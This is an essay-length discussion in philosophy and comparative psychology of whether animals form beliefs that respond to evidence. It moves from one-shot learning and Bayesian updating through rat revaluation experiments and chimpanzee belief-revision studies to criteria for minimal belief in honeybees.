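Weaver (2015), in *How One-Shot Learning Unfolds in the Brain*, gives the example of a restaurant customer who eats oysters for the first time, then her usual chicken, and breaks out in hives that evening. She blames the oysters because she has often eaten chicken without becoming ill. Each of those meals was weak evidence that chicken is safe for her, and together they make a single reaction informative about oysters. Rats also tend to blame a new food, but the customer can revise her judgment without eating either dish again. If she hears that the restaurant cooked the chicken in an oil she had never tried, she has a reason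 to suspect the chicken too.

Animals can learn quickly by using background knowledge they acquired slowly. In the 1940s the American psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems. In each one, a monkey chose repeatedly between two objects, one of which always had food under it. After several trials, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. The monkeys learned the early problems gradually, but after a great many problems they usually chose correctly from the second trial onwards. Harlow called this a learning set.

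Suppose a monkey finds food under a red box on the first trial of a problem. If the monkey is 99% sure that the food always stays with one object and otherwise turns up at random, it should now expect food under the red box with probability 0.995. A beginner that thinks there is only a 10% chance that the food stays with one object should expect it there with probability 0.55. The same reward is weaker evidence for the beginner because it doesn't yet know that the food stays with one object.

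The experienced monkey may have acquired a habit of going back to an object after finding food and switching after finding none, rather than weighing hypotheses. Reward on the earlier problems could have built this habit, which would produce the right choice without any view about where the food is. To tell the two apart, an experimenter might let the monkey see a rival take the food from under the red box just before the monkey lifts it. A monkey following the habit would choose the other object on the next trial. But the empty space is no evidence that the red box is the wrong one, so a monkey weighing the evidence should go back to it.

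### Blaming one cause out of several

Lee, O'Doherty and Shimojo (2015), in *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain*, studied when people attribute an outcome to something they have met only once. In each round, 47 participants watched five sequences of pictures, and each sequence was followed by a gain or loss of money. One picture and one of the two outcomes appeared only once in the round. At the end of the round, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much each picture had caused the rare outcome.

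If the rare picture had appeared in the same sequence as the rare outcome, most participants thought the picture was the most likely cause, no matter how long before the outcome it had appeared. They didn't favour the picture if it had appeared with the common outcome.

This was a sensible judgement, since the other pictures had also appeared without the rare outcome. But it doesn't show that anyone compared hypotheses, because under the Rescorla-Wagner rule those pictures would lose strength each time the rare outcome failed to follow them. Lee and colleagues tested how well their own model and seven rivals predicted the ratings, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule came second.

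Their own model, which did best, represents a Bayesian learner with an estimate of how strongly each picture causes the outcome and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The learning rate for a picture depends on how its uncertainty compares with that of the other pictures, through a formula called the softmax:

learning rate for picture i = exp(τuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τuⱼ)

Here u is a picture's uncertainty, and τ determines how much differences in uncertainty matter. Three equally uncertain pictures each get a rate of one third. If τ is 50 and the uncertainties are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, the third picture gets a rate of 0.86 and the others get 0.07 each, so almost all the learning on that trial concerns the third picture.

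Novelty alone can't explain the results. Lee and colleagues classed the top tenth of learning rates as one-shot learning, and about 40% of these cases involved familiar pictures. Participants also made stronger judgements in rounds where the model predicted one-shot learning, whether they blamed the rare picture or the familiar ones.

Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Their hippocampus became more active only when their learning rates were highest. At those times, its activity also rose and fell with activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that tracked uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest that this prefrontal region may switch one-shot learning on. Scans like these can show that two regions are active together, but not that one controls the other.

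Uncertainty is a good reason to learn a lot from an outcome only if the outcome is informative. If a participant discovered that the computer had chosen the wins and losses at random, she should stop blaming any picture for the losses, however uncertain she had been about it.

### Overriding and undermining evidence

That discovery would be an undermining defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Overriding evidence instead gives a reason to believe the opposite. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) illustrate overriding evidence with someone who thinks his phone is on the dining table and then sees the table with no phone on it.

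The two should affect the tenant, whose credence is now 0.85, differently. Suppose a laboratory tests the water and finds no lead, which is 200 times more probable if the water is clean. Her odds that it contains lead fall from 50:9 to 1:36, a credence of about 0.03. If instead the caretaker tells her that the notice is left over from last year, she learns nothing about this year's water. The old notice would be on the door whether or not there is lead now, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and her credence should go back to 0.10.

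To go back by the right amount, she has to remember what the notice contributed. A learner that stored only the number 0.85 couldn't work this out, and neither could an animal that has only an associative strength for each cue.

Melis and Monsó also distinguish unreflective from reflective responsiveness to evidence. An animal that responds unreflectively changes its belief because of the evidence, without thinking of it as evidence. In their example, a thirsty gazelle finds a waterhole quiet and takes it to be safe, then hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. To respond reflectively, a thinker has to identify something as evidence and assess it. Bill does both when someone asks him why he expects the unions to call off a rail strike, and he answers that he heard on the radio that the workers had got what they demanded.

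Bill uses language for this, but Melis and Monsó think an animal could respond reflectively without it, by distrusting an unreliable source. This would require the animal to pick out the information from that source and judge it likely to be misleading. Ignoring a source that has often been wrong isn't enough to show this, because the animal may just be tired of following it. They would find it more convincing if the animal ignored the source the first time the two met in a new situation.

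The vervets that heard recordings of false alarms came close to this. After repeatedly hearing one monkey's call for a rival group when no group was there, the others soon lost interest in the call she used to signal a fight with another group, too. But they didn't ignore the second call from the start, and the two calls have similar meanings, so their loss of interest may simply have spread from one to the other.

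Some undermining evidence requires no reflection, and Melis and Monsó restrict their claim to cases that involve evaluating a source or a piece of evidence. The tenant may come to believe that the caretaker put up the notice because there was lead last year. This explains the notice, so she no longer needs to suppose that there is lead now. She has thought about pipes, dates and caretakers, but needn't have thought about evidence. An animal could therefore discount a misleading observation, and have beliefs that respond to evidence, without thinking about its reasons.

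### When people do not change their minds

Requiring beliefs to respond to evidence, even unreflectively, may be too strict, since people often keep their beliefs when they have good evidence against them. Mandelbaum describes a study by Taylor and Ahn in which participants read patients' records and concluded that one invented disease led to another. They then read twenty more records in which a third disease led to both, but kept their original theory even though they had no personal stake in these diseases.

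Mandelbaum thinks that a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson is even harder to reconcile with Bayes's rule. Participants read an invented news report about letters in which the writers of the New Testament admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who rejected the report believed as strongly as before, while those who accepted it reported believing more strongly. No choice of prior can make this increase rational, because an observation that is less probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false has a likelihood ratio below 1 and must lower the odds.

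Mandelbaum attributes such results to a "psychological immune system". Evidence against what we believe is unpleasant, and we adjust our beliefs to escape the discomfort. If a belief matters little to us, keeping it is often easier than changing it. If it is part of how we see ourselves, the threat is greater, and we may respond by strengthening the belief. On this account, resisting evidence is part of how belief normally works, so a test for belief that required responsiveness to evidence would exclude many of the convictions people care about most.

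In his published reply, Haydar argues that the evidence for this strengthening is poor. Only twelve believers in Batson's experiment accepted the report, and they all came from one youth programme for high-school girls in New Jersey. Wood and Porter later looked for the same effect in fifty-two cases, with more than 10,100 participants, and never found it. In another study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both reported more extreme views after reading the same mixed evidence. Later researchers found this shift only when they asked participants how their views had changed, not when they measured those views before and after. People also give more moderate answers to political questions when researchers pay them small sums for being right, so they may sometimes exaggerate their beliefs out of loyalty to a group.

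Haydar explains the remaining stubbornness much as he explained the behaviour of Garcia's rats, by arguing that the mind has to work with only a sample of the evidence. If it favours evidence that has been useful before, the considerations that first led someone to a view will keep coming up whenever she thinks about it. She might sincerely accept a report that undermines her faith but still not draw on it the next time she considers whether God exists.

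This is possible, but it would explain almost any failure to change one's mind, and Haydar admits that researchers know little about what determines the sample. It also leaves much of Mandelbaum's objection unanswered. If new evidence never enters the sample, the belief doesn't respond to it, even if the mind updates perfectly on everything else. The failed replications are a better reply, but they mainly cast doubt on the claim that people strengthen their beliefs, not on the many cases in which people simply keep them.

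### The capacity to revise

Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that belief requires only the ability to respond to evidence, which someone who ignores evidence may still have. On this view, someone who has strong, undefeated evidence against her belief must be able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. She needn't be inclined to revise it, or able to do so at will.

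Helton starts from the claim that people rationally ought to revise their beliefs when they have such evidence. She adds that someone who ought to revise a mental state must be able to do so. Someone who can't read Mandarin, for instance, isn't irrational for failing to correct her beliefs in light of a Mandarin text. It follows that people can revise their beliefs, and that a state someone can't revise must be something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence.

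This allows for a good deal of stubbornness. A man might be so fond of his friend that he can't accept that she is a thief. Helton still counts his view that she isn't one as a belief, as long as he would change his mind if he lost his affection for her. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton compares such cases to a glass wrapped in padding, which is still breakable although it won't break when struck. She also cites an experiment on people's views about drugs that enhance mental performance. Participants tended to read arguments they already agreed with, and hardly changed their minds. But when the experimenters encouraged them to read an argument on the other side, their views became more moderate.

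Sheryl, an invented character, is a harder case for Helton's view. She learns that her local market is on Fridays, and a small brain lesion then leaves her unable to change her mind, even after the market moves to Sundays. She still tells people that it is on Fridays and turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. Helton denies that Sheryl believes this, and argues that a pretence can have just as much influence. Her example is Carolyn, a teenager in a novel, who insists that her uncle is a vampire, and acts accordingly, because she can't face that he molests her.

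But Carolyn has the fantasy because at some level she knows the truth, and nothing like that is true of Sheryl. It seems more natural to say that Sheryl has a belief that the lesion prevents her from revising in response to evidence. Someone who agreed could still hold a weaker version of Helton's view, that belief is a kind of state its owner can *normally* revise.

Either version gives another reason to deny that the diner's aversion to lutefisk is a belief, since knowing that the fish was harmless doesn't change the aversion.

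The rat's case is less clear. Suppose a faulty switch caused all the rat's shocks and someone has since repaired it. The rat can't understand this, just as most people can't read Mandarin, so by Helton's reasoning it has no obligation to revise anything. If it goes on fearing the tone, that doesn't count against its having a belief. In general, the less evidence a learner can understand, the more easily it meets Helton's condition, and a learner that could understand no counter-evidence would meet it trivially. Helton offers the condition as only one requirement for belief, so this isn't an objection. But an animal's failure to revise counts against its having a belief only if the animal can understand the counter-evidence.

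## Experiments that separate evidence from mere pairing

An experimenter can't tell a rat that a switch was faulty, so to test whether the rat's expectations respond to evidence, she has to use evidence it can understand. She also has to know what the rat would do if it took that evidence into account. This is hard, because almost any action fits almost any belief if the animal has a suitable desire. Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) offers a rule for choosing between the possible explanations.

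### What a single action can show

An animal that climbs a tree may want food and think that the top of the tree is edible, or it may want warmth and think that there is a fire up there. Bennett points out that anyone can make up such a belief and desire to explain each thing the animal does, and that these explanations predict nothing about what it will do next, so he says that "one-shot deals are uninterpretable".

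His solution assumes that an animal's basic desires change slowly, or change quickly only for reasons that an observer can see, such as a large meal. The observer can then compare what the animal does in many situations and work out what it tends to believe in each. Slightly simplified, his rule is this:

We are justified in attributing to an animal the belief that P only if its behaviour occurs across a range of situations that have P in common but no simpler feature.

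A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical does not pass, even if the waving usually brings food, because an observer can describe all the situations by the chemical, without mentioning food. Another animal might respond to sights, sounds and smells that are alike only in suggesting that food is available. An observer would need the idea of food to say what these situations have in common, and could then attribute a belief about food. The rule allows for mistakes, because a situation also counts if it merely resembles, to the animal's senses, one in which P is true. The behaviour can be the same every time, so a monkey that gives one kind of warning call in response to many different signs of a predator can pass.

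The tenant would pass the test easily, because she would stop drinking from the tap if she read a notice, heard a recorded message from the water company or saw a plumber carrying old lead pipes out of the cellar. These events look and sound different, but all are evidence of lead.

We can also use Bennett's rule about single actions to study learning from a single event. An animal that changes after one experience may have acquired a belief, an urge or a disgust. To find out which, an experimenter needs many different experiences that are evidence for the same thing, and others that look similar but are evidence for something else. The animal need not have any of these experiences more than once.

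This seems to conflict with his earlier defence of anecdotes about animals. The two views are compatible if we already know from the animal's other behaviour what it wants and how it usually finds things out. A single clever act by an animal we knew nothing about would show very little.

The rule's obvious weakness is that an experimenter who can't find anything simpler that unites the situations may not have looked hard enough. In most of the disputes over rats, critics later proposed something simpler.

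### Changing one part of what a rat has learned

In a revaluation test, an experimenter changes one piece of what an animal has learned and then checks whether related behaviour changes without retraining. The oldest kind is sensory preconditioning. Brogden reported it in dogs in 1939, and researchers have since found it in rats. The rat first hears a tone followed by a light. The experimenter then pairs the light alone with a shock. When she plays the tone again, the rat is afraid of it, although no shock has ever followed the tone. Control rats that got the tone and light separately in the first stage fear the tone much less.

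The Rescorla-Wagner rule, applied only to how strongly each cue predicts shock, wrongly implies that the rat will not respond to the tone. Under the rule, the tone gains no strength in the first stage because there is no shock, and none in the second because the tone is absent. So it looks as if the rat has reasoned that the tone brings the light, the light brings a shock, and a shock is therefore coming.

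But two associations would have the same effect. The tone could remind the rat of the light, and the thought of the light could frighten it. Or the light could remind the rat of the tone during the second stage, linking the remembered tone directly to the shock. In 1972 Rizley and Rescorla showed that the order of training matters. When rats met the tone with the light before they learned about the light and shock, presenting the light alone until they stopped fearing it also reduced their fear of the tone. But if they learned about the light and shock first, their fear of the tone outlasted their fear of the light, so the tone seems to have become frightening in its own right. Sensory preconditioning shows that a rat can combine two things it learned separately, but a chain of associations explains it well.

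Devaluation experiments apply a similar test to actions. In the best-known one, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. Away from the lever, Adams and Dickinson then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food by pairing that food with a lithium injection. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting pellets, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

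If reward had only strengthened an urge to press at the sight of the lever, both groups should have pressed equally, since pressing had never made any rat ill. The rats must have learned something about which food the lever produced. Papineau and Heyes proposed the same test for quail. It partly answers Evans, who thought that a rat uses what it has learned for only one purpose, because these rats used what they knew about the lever first to get a food and later to avoid it.

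Further training can remove this flexibility. In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The longer-trained rats' behaviour depended less on what the lever produced, even though they had more evidence about it.

### The watermelon experiment

Savanah (2015), in *Can Rats Reason?*, retells how Dickinson learned something about one-trial aversions on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time at a market and found that it quenched his thirst very well. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. Two days later, thirsty again, he went back to the market for more watermelon, and it made him feel ill. He had acquired an aversion to watermelon but didn't know it until he tasted some.

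Balleine and Dickinson (1991) tested whether the same thing happens to rats. In a single session, rats pressed a lever for sugar solution. Half then got a lithium injection immediately, and the other half got it six hours later, too late to produce an aversion. Next, half of each group drank sugar solution and half drank water. All of them then had the lever again, without any reward. Savanah gives these results:

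| Lithium injection | Drink before the test | Lever presses | Visits to the food tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sugar solution | 62 | 61 |
| Immediate | Water | 130 | 53 |
| Six hours later | Sugar solution | 120 | 110 |
| Six hours later | Water | 132 | 148 |

The rats that had been ill but had not tasted the sugar again pressed as often as rats with no aversion. Those that had tasted it again pressed about half as often. This helps answer whether Garcia's poisoned rats expected to be ill or only disliked the taste. If one pairing had taught the rats that the sugar would make them ill, they should have stopped working for it straight away, without needing to taste it again. They seem instead to have been in Dickinson's position, with a disgust that did not yet affect what they sought.

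The last column complicates this, because the rats that had been ill visited the food tray less often whether or not they had tasted the sugar again. Savanah suggests that the tray reminded them of sugar, which reminded them of sickness. The aversion therefore reduced tray visits immediately but affected the other response only after a further taste. We would expect a belief that was available to guide whatever the rat did to affect both responses immediately.

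Savanah admits that this chain doesn't explain the lever presses. His explanation is that the rats had no concepts but detected what the lever and the sugar "afford", the psychologist James Gibson's term for what things offer an animal. He may be right that the rats had no concepts, but they still had to combine what they learned about the lever on one day with what they learned about the sugar on another.

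He also objects that a reasoning rat would have stopped pressing altogether. This objection is weak because a rat might press partly from habit or be unsure what the lever would produce this time, and people who have good reason to stop doing something often only do it less. The experiment shows that rats can use associations flexibly, but not that they weighed evidence, because it didn't vary how well the evidence supported what they had learned.

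### The same pairings with a different meaning

Suppose shrimp gives you a rash, and shrimp with peanuts gives you the same rash. You can reasonably conclude that peanuts are harmless only if two allergens would cause a worse rash than one. If rashes never get any worse, you can't learn anything about peanuts from the second meal. Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning to study blocking, in which rats learn little about a new cue when it appears with one that already predicts the shock.

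In one experiment, some rats first learned that two cues for shock, when presented together, were followed by a shock no stronger than the one that followed either cue alone. Other rats had similar training that did not teach them this. All the rats then learned that a cue, A, predicts a shock, and later received A together with a new cue, X, followed by the same shock. The researchers measured the rats' fear of X by counting how often they pressed a lever for water, when thirsty, while X was on.

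Rats that had no reason to think shocks could add up feared X, so blocking did not occur, while the other rats showed the usual blocking. Both groups received the same pairings of A and X with shock, but the earlier training had changed what those pairings were evidence for. In other experiments, the researchers taught rats that shocks do add up, or that a stronger shock was possible, and the results again mostly matched what a reasoner would conclude.

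Haselgrove (2010) then reproduced the results in a simulation using the Rescorla-Wagner rule. He assumed that the cues shared some features, so some of the associative strength from the early training carried over to later cues. Savanah finds this plausible because five of the six cues were sounds and all training took place in identical chambers. Other researchers have questioned the assumption, though they grant that some associative model may explain the findings. The rat experiments are still the best evidence that rats take account of what a pairing is evidence for, but a version whose cues shared as little as possible would be much more convincing.

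### Seeing a signal and producing it

A falling barometer needle is a reason to expect a storm, but not if you pushed the needle down yourself, because then your finger moved it rather than the air pressure. An associative link between falling needles and storms would produce the same expectation in both cases. In 2006 Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues reported that rats distinguish between observing an event and causing it themselves.

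Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a ten-second light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by sugar solution, and that a noise came together with sugar. They then put a lever in the cage for the first time. Some rats could produce the tone by pressing it. Other rats heard the tone at the same moments as the first group, whatever they did themselves. The researchers counted how often each rat put its nose into the food tray.

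A rat that only hears the tone might conclude that the light caused it, that the rat missed the light, and that food should be there too. If the rat produced the tone itself, it has no reason to think there was a light. The rats did search for food less when they had produced the tone themselves. Who produced the signal mattered less when it was the noise, which was supposed to cause food directly. Blaisdell and colleagues argued that no associative theory could explain these results.

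One simpler explanation is that a rat busy with a lever has less time to put its nose in a tray. Dwyer, Starns and Honey repeated the experiment in 2009, also counted lever presses, and found that rats which pressed more searched less. Producing the signal reduced searching after the noise at least as much as after the tone, so the experiment did not reproduce the pattern that had suggested causal reasoning. In 2012 Burgess, Dwyer and Honey tried to remove the competition between the two responses, for instance by taking the lever away as soon as a rat had pressed it. The original result still didn't appear, and in one experiment the rats searched more after producing the tone themselves.

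Savanah notes that the training also differed between the two signals. The noise always came at the same time as food, while the light came before food half the time and before the tone the other half. Any comparison between the noise and the tone therefore mixes a difference in causal structure with differences in timing and reliability.

The reasoning attributed to the rats is also odd, because the light was followed by either the tone or food, never both. If the rats kept track of this, the tone was evidence that food was *not* coming. Blaisdell answers that after only a few trials, rats combine the separate relationships and haven't yet learned that the tone and food never occur together. That may be true, but it makes the rats that heard the tone look much like rats in sensory preconditioning, whose behavior an associative chain can explain.

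Savanah asks why a rational animal would repeatedly assume that it had missed the light. Blaisdell, Waldmann and their colleagues had tested a similar question in 2009. After sensory preconditioning, they played the tone to rats with the light bulb either visible and unlit or hidden behind a cover. The rats searched for food more when the bulb was hidden, as they would if they distinguished between a light that was off and a light that might be on.

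In 2016 Dwyer and Waldmann, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute about levers, wrote a joint paper comparing two explanations of this finding. Rats might represent more than they sense, so that a cover leaves them uncertain about the light, or they might represent only what they sense and respond to some feature of the covering itself. Dwyer and Waldmann worked out together what both explanations would predict. The lever experiments had no such agreed test, and after the failed replications they are poor evidence that rats understand their own interventions.

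### A test for rats to fail

Savanah concludes that no experiment yet shows that rats can reason, and proposes one that would. In his Staircase Test, a rat learns to push two blocks, one twice as tall as the other. It separately learns to climb onto the smaller block. It also learns, by climbing a ramp, that there is food on a platform as high as three small blocks. The experimenter then removes the ramp and leaves the blocks far apart. To get the food, the rat would have to push the blocks together under the platform and climb them like stairs. Savanah would accept a single success as proof, but predicts that no rat will ever succeed.

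By Bennett's standard, a single success would prove little. A 1984 experiment also gives reason to be wary of relying on this test. Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a toy banana. When they hung the banana out of reach and placed the box some way off, the pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Epstein thought their earlier conditioning explained this, but someone who saw only the final performance might well have called it reasoning.

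Failure would not show much either, because Savanah is looking for conscious inference with concepts, which requires more than a belief that responds to evidence. A rat that cannot plan a staircase could still sensibly revise its belief about where the food is.

### Apes that look again

Chimpanzees and other apes are easier to test on this simpler question because they will look for food in boxes and point to or reach for the one they prefer. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, gave 18 apes a choice between two boxes with windows, through which they could see that one box contained a larger reward. After the ape chose, the experimenter turned both boxes to show a second window in each. The same reward still looked larger on some trials, but on others lenses made it look smaller than the other one. The ape could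 then choose again at once, or first look into the boxes from above.

The apes looked more often when the two views conflicted, as did 66 five-year-old children, but 64 three-year-olds did not. The evidence for the apes alone is weaker than these results suggest, because the statistical test combined all three groups and detected no difference between them.

O'Madagain and colleagues checked which box participants looked into first, since an ape puzzled by the second view might look again without comparing that view with what it had seen before. When the views conflicted, participants were more likely to start with the box that the second view counted against than when they didn't. The second view was the same in both conditions, so the earlier view must still have been affecting them.

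Conflict may simply make an animal hesitate, and the animal may have learned to look around when it hesitates. This explanation is harder to rule out. O'Madagain and colleagues reply that an ape following such a rule would search at random, whereas these apes looked into the boxes. But in warm-up trials, participants could find the reward only by looking in from above, and the researchers excluded any participant that didn't do so. An ape could have learned from those trials to look into the boxes when it is stuck. Melis and Monsó think the apes were weighing conflicting evidence, though they accept that this need not involve any thoughts about the evidence itself.

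Melis and Monsó describe a 2016 study in which Krachun and colleagues also used lenses, to test whether chimpanzees can discount what they see. The lenses made a large grape look small and a small one look large. Every chimpanzee managed to choose the grape that was really larger. They could have been following a rule to pick whichever looked smaller, but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such a rule.

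### When a stone explains the noise

When Melis and Monsó published *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* in 2023, they knew of no study designed to test whether animals respond to undermining evidence. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues reported one in 2025, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. In all five of its experiments, run at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, chimpanzees had to find food hidden in one of several boxes.

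In the simplest experiment, a chimpanzee got a clue to one of two boxes and chose, then got a clue to the other box and chose again. The strong clue was seeing food through a glass pane, and the weak one was hearing something move when the experimenter shook the box. The strong clue sometimes came first and sometimes second. A chimpanzee would switch every time if it always trusted the latest clue, and never if it stuck to its first opinion. According to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on this research, 15 chimpanzees were much more likely to switch if the weak clue had come first.

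The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different pair of clues. Hearing food in a shaken box was now the strong clue, and a trail of food leading towards a box was the weak one. The chimpanzees again switched more often when the weak clue came first. So the same rattle could make them give up their first choice in this experiment, though it usually hadn't in the earlier one.

These two results show that the strength of the evidence mattered, but learned associations could explain them. A chimpanzee might have learned from experience how often the sight, the rattle and the trail each lead to food. It could then choose the box whose clue had the strongest association with food. That would be weighing evidence in a minimal sense, but it wouldn't require understanding why one clue was better than another.

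Two more experiments examined what the chimpanzees remembered. In one, they had strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for a second and none for a third. The experimenter then took the first box away. A chimpanzee that had noted only the strong evidence would have to guess between the other two, while one that also remembered the weak evidence should choose the second.

The other experiment tested repeated evidence. A chimpanzee heard food in one box, saw food in another and chose between them. On some trials, the experimenter then shook the first box again, which repeated what the chimpanzee already knew. On others, the chimpanzee heard another piece of food drop into that box, which was new evidence. A chimpanzee that weighed evidence should switch to the first box more often after the new sound, though it might also do so because two pieces of food are better than one. Scientific American's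 *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that in these experiments the animals almost always chose the box that a model of rational choice predicted.

The remaining experiment used undermining evidence. A chimpanzee had a weak clue that food was in one box and a stronger clue that it was in the other, and chose the box with the stronger clue. If that clue was a rattle, the experimenter then took either a stone or a leaf out of the box. Only the stone could have made the noise, so only the stone gave the chimpanzee a reason to doubt that it had heard food. If the clue was food seen through blurry glass, the experimenter revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen with no picture. Twenty-two chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (p < 0.001). *Rational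 Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports no detectable difference between trials where the original clue was a sound and trials where it was a sight.

This is much harder to explain by association. The stone and the leaf both came out of the chosen box, and neither was the expected food, but only the stone could have caused the rattle. Chimpanzees eat leaves, though, so the leaf may have been a little more attractive. The picture provides even stronger evidence, since a picture of an apple should, if anything, remind a chimpanzee of apples and draw it towards the box.

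The data files for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* describe a control for the possibility that chimpanzees simply dislike boxes with stones or pictures in them. In this control, the animals saw the stone or the picture without any earlier clue. The researchers also fitted a model in which this dislike alone explained the choices, and compared it with the model of rational choice. Their conclusion that the chimpanzees responded rationally depends partly on that comparison.

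Together, the experiments come close to what Bennett asked for. The chimpanzees used a glimpse of food, a rattle, a trail and the sound of something falling. They stopped relying on a clue when something else explained it. It is hard to say what these situations have in common without mentioning evidence of where the food is.

Schleihauf and colleagues go further and say that the chimpanzees reflected on the evidence metacognitively, but the results don't require this. When the stone appears, a chimpanzee may think that the stone made the noise, and so no longer have a reason to suppose that there is food in the box. Like the tenant's thoughts about the caretaker, this need not involve any thought about evidence. The chimpanzee's belief would still respond to evidence, which is the more important result.

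Two further findings support the view that chimpanzees hold such beliefs with more or less confidence. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered to exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted the exchange more often if they hadn't seen where the food went. When they learned what was in the cup they hadn't chosen, they changed their choices accordingly.

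Evidence from others seems to matter less to apes. In another experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, 17 apes saw food go into one box and then saw a partner choose the other. The children looked again before choosing, but the apes showed little sign of doubt. The apes did notice their partner's choices, since they followed them 63% of the time when they had no information of their own. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes a later experiment in which chimpanzees could tell whether a competitor had evidence for its choice. They changed their minds more often when the competitor had evidence and they had none than in the reverse case, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.043).

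Dogs can apparently discount a particular informant. Melis and Monsó report that dogs in a study by Takaoka and colleagues stopped following a person's directions to food after that person had misled them. The dogs followed directions again when a new person gave them, so they had not just grown tired of the task. But the experiment doesn't show that the dogs thought of the first person as unreliable, because they would have done the same if they had only linked that person with finding no food.

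### Fear that one sentence can remove

An experimenter can tell people, but not rats, that the shocks have stopped. In 1937 Cook and Harris told participants that a shock would follow a light, and measured how much their skin sweated. The participants began to react to the light before any shock had followed it. When Cook and Harris said that there would be no more shocks, the reaction quickly fell. In 1968 Wilson trained people with two signals, only one of which was followed by a shock, and then told them that the shock would now follow the other signal instead. Their reactions to the two signals reversed at once.

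No new pairings had occurred, so the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no change in either case. By Mandelbaum's test, a state that changes when someone gives a good reason isn't an association. The same light also became frightening or harmless according to the instructions participants had heard, so their fear depended on what the light was evidence for.

This doesn't rule out an associative link. A person might both believe that a shock is coming and have a link between the light and the shock, and the belief might affect sweating so much that it hides the link. If so, some reactions should survive the instruction. In 1977 Hugdahl and Öhman reported that when they told participants the shocks were over, reactions to pictures of circles and triangles disappeared, but reactions to pictures of snakes and spiders persisted. The participants had all heard the same sentence, so what they had reason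 to believe can't easily explain the difference. They may have been slower to believe it about snakes, but it seems more likely that part of their fear did not depend on their beliefs about shocks.

### When expectation and reaction move apart

In 1985, Pierre Perruchet found a way to separate evidence from mere pairing. His participants heard a tone that was followed by a puff of air to the eye on half the trials, in random order. People begin to blink at such a tone before the puff arrives. Perruchet recorded these blinks and also asked participants how strongly they expected a puff.

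A random order sometimes produces several puffs in a row, or several tones in a row without a puff. After a run of puffs, participants less strongly expected another puff but blinked more. After a run of tones without puffs, they more strongly expected a puff but blinked less. Their expectations followed the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken idea that a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails.

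The blinks changed as an associative strength would. If a tone's strength is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.3, three puffs in a row raise it to about 0.83, while three omissions lower it to about 0.17. It is difficult to see how the participants' expectation could have caused the blinks, since the blinks became more frequent as the expectation declined. Those who think people learn only by forming propositions would have to find some other belief that strengthened as the reported one weakened.

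A better reply is that the blinks may not reflect learning about the tone at all. A recent puff might leave the eyelid ready to blink at anything, and that readiness would build up over a run of puffs. Researchers can test this by giving people runs of puffs without tones. In 2016 Weidemann and colleagues concluded that this readiness and associative learning both contribute to the effect. If they are right, part of the effect is still evidence for a link that works independently of what a person expects.

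Balleine and Dickinson's rats showed a similar split. If they had been ill but had not tasted the sugar again, they avoided the food tray but still pressed the lever. One response to a signal can therefore be a poor guide to what else an animal has learned about it. If Perruchet had recorded only blinks, he would have inferred the opposite of what his participants expected.

The expectation was not a good response to the evidence either. The tones came in random order with a puff on half of them, so someone who knew this should have kept her credence at one half whatever had just happened. After three puffs in a row, the participants' expectations were too low, and they blinked as if a puff had become more likely. But if someone explained the gambler's fallacy to them, they might correct their expectations, while there is much less reason to think that the explanation would change how often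 they blinked.

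## What the distinction implies for insects and other simple animals

Researchers can't ask a bee what it expects, as Perruchet asked his participants, or tell a fly that the shocks have stopped, so they have to rely on what insects do. Much insect behaviour is rigid. For example, when some ants smell oleic acid, which dead ants give off, they carry the source out of the nest. Someone who knows that an ant has detected the smell can predict its next action fairly exactly, without knowing what else it has learned or what it wants. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, treat this as a clear case of behaviour without belief.

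An animal can learn and still be like the ant in this respect. The piping plover, a shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but when it takes something near the nest for a predator, the display is its only response. Learning has changed what triggers the display, but the bird can't use what it has learned in any other way.

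### Criteria for a minimal belief

Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) presents Starzak and Newen's account as four criteria. The honeybee's waggle dance makes it a good insect to test against them. A forager that has found food runs in a straight line on the comb, waggling her body. The angle of the run shows other bees the direction of the food relative to the sun, and its duration shows the distance.

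| Criterion | The honeybee |
|---|---|
| The animal has information about the world that does not simply set off a reaction | A forager stores the location of food for many minutes before she dances |
| It can combine the same information with different motives | She can use the location to fly back to the food or to direct others to it |
| The information has separate parts | She represents the direction, location and richness of the source |
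| It can recombine these parts in new ways | She combines the direction with the sun's present position, but this is part of a fixed routine |

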